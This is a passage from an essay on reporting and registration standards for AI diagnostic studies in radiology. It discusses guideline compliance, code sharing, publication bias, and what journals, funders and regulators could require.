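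Randomised trials of AI are reported much more completely. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that 65 trials met a median of 90% of the items in CONSORT-AI, the equivalent guideline for trials. But only 10 of the trials reported using it, so the checklist probably isn't the main reason for this. Gary Collins, who led the work on TRIPOD+AI, notes that protocols and registration are the norm in clinical trials but rare in prediction research. Trial teams were already used to planning and documenting their work, although they often failed to cite a protocol.

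The original STARD list of 2003 improved reporting slightly. Later evaluations found that studies reported 1.4 more items on average (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2), according to *STARD 2015*.

The share of papers with negative findings is a more direct measure of whether weak results get published than any of these figures. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* reports that this share was 1 in 149 in the sample of radiomics papers that Kocak, Bulut and colleagues examined. If new policies raised it to 10%, a repeat of the study with the same sample size would find about 15 negative papers, enough to detect the change easily.

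### What journals, funders and regulators can require

*Meta-research on reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2024) reviewed the author instructions of 98 imaging journals as of September 2023 and found that only 5 encouraged an AI-specific guideline, and 3 of those required a completed checklist. Seventy-five encouraged at least one guideline unrelated to modelling, and 36 of those required the checklist. Many of the journals were therefore already collecting checklists, but few required one specific to AI. TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI came out later, so some policies have probably changed.

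Requirements seem to work better than encouragement. The same paper cites a surgical journal where compliance with three general guidelines improved greatly after it made completed checklists compulsory. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues found that authors who had to make a statement about sharing data and code were more likely to share them. Of the 257 papers they examined, only 6% shared data or used public data, and 7% shared code. Both comparisons are observational, and authors who dislike sharing may submit elsewhere.

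The BMJ has required code-sharing statements since May 2024, but these statements don't ensure that the code is reproducible. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues cite a study of AI papers in radiology in which 34% shared their code and a third of those, or about 11% of all the papers, had reproducible code. Editors could ask a reviewer to run the code before accepting a paper.

At the 2026 ECR, Luis Marti-Bonmati of La Fe hospital in Valencia proposed that journals affiliated with the European Society of Radiology consider requiring authors to deposit their data in EUCAIM, the EU's cancer imaging infrastructure, as a condition of publication. He also suggested that perhaps no AI paper should be published without independent validation. Requiring validation would improve the evidence but could worsen publication bias, because a team whose model failed before validation would have nowhere to report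 it. Journals could avoid this by accepting short reports of failed models without such validation.

Funders can influence studies that never reach a journal. Susanna Lee, editor of *Radiology: Advances*, told the congress that public funders almost always require a data-sharing plan and enforce it by withholding future funding, while industry funders rarely ask for one. Public funders could use the same penalty to make teams post their accuracy results on a register, even if they never publish a paper.

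Regulators are better placed to deal with unreported industry studies. A regulator could ask each manufacturer for a list of every accuracy study of its product, including abandoned ones, and publish that list with the approval summary. Reviewers would then know how many studies they were missing.

### Objections

The protocol only has to cover the final test, so a team can register a study even if it can't plan its exploratory work. It can build 500 models on its training patients, then register one of them before it opens the test set. Teams with too few patients to set any aside for a final test can publish their results as exploratory and say how many models they tried.

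Plans also change for good reasons. The umbrella review of CLAIM was unregistered, and its researchers explained that they had to adapt their methods as they went along. Registers that keep dated versions allow for such changes, because readers can see what changed and whether it changed before or after the results.

Registering a study is quick compared with the months that researchers spend preparing and anonymising scans. Sharing the scans is much more expensive. Lee put the cost of data managers, anonymisation, computing and storage at roughly 6% of grant awards at one US institution. Small teams without grants could reasonably release only their tables, code and predictions, which are what a meta-analysis needs.

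The most serious objection to a reporting checklist is that it doesn't make anyone do good research. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to develop a model and is not a tool for judging quality. A team could test 30 models on its test patients, describe all 30, recommend the best and still comply with every item. The result for the recommended model would still be biased, but a reviewer could see the other 29 and extract the median result instead.

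False claims on checklists are harder to deal with, since a reader who trusts them is worse off than one with no checklist. Editors can discourage false claims without verifying every item. They can compare the registration date with the analysis date, open the code link, and check whether the predictions file has as many rows as the paper has test patients.
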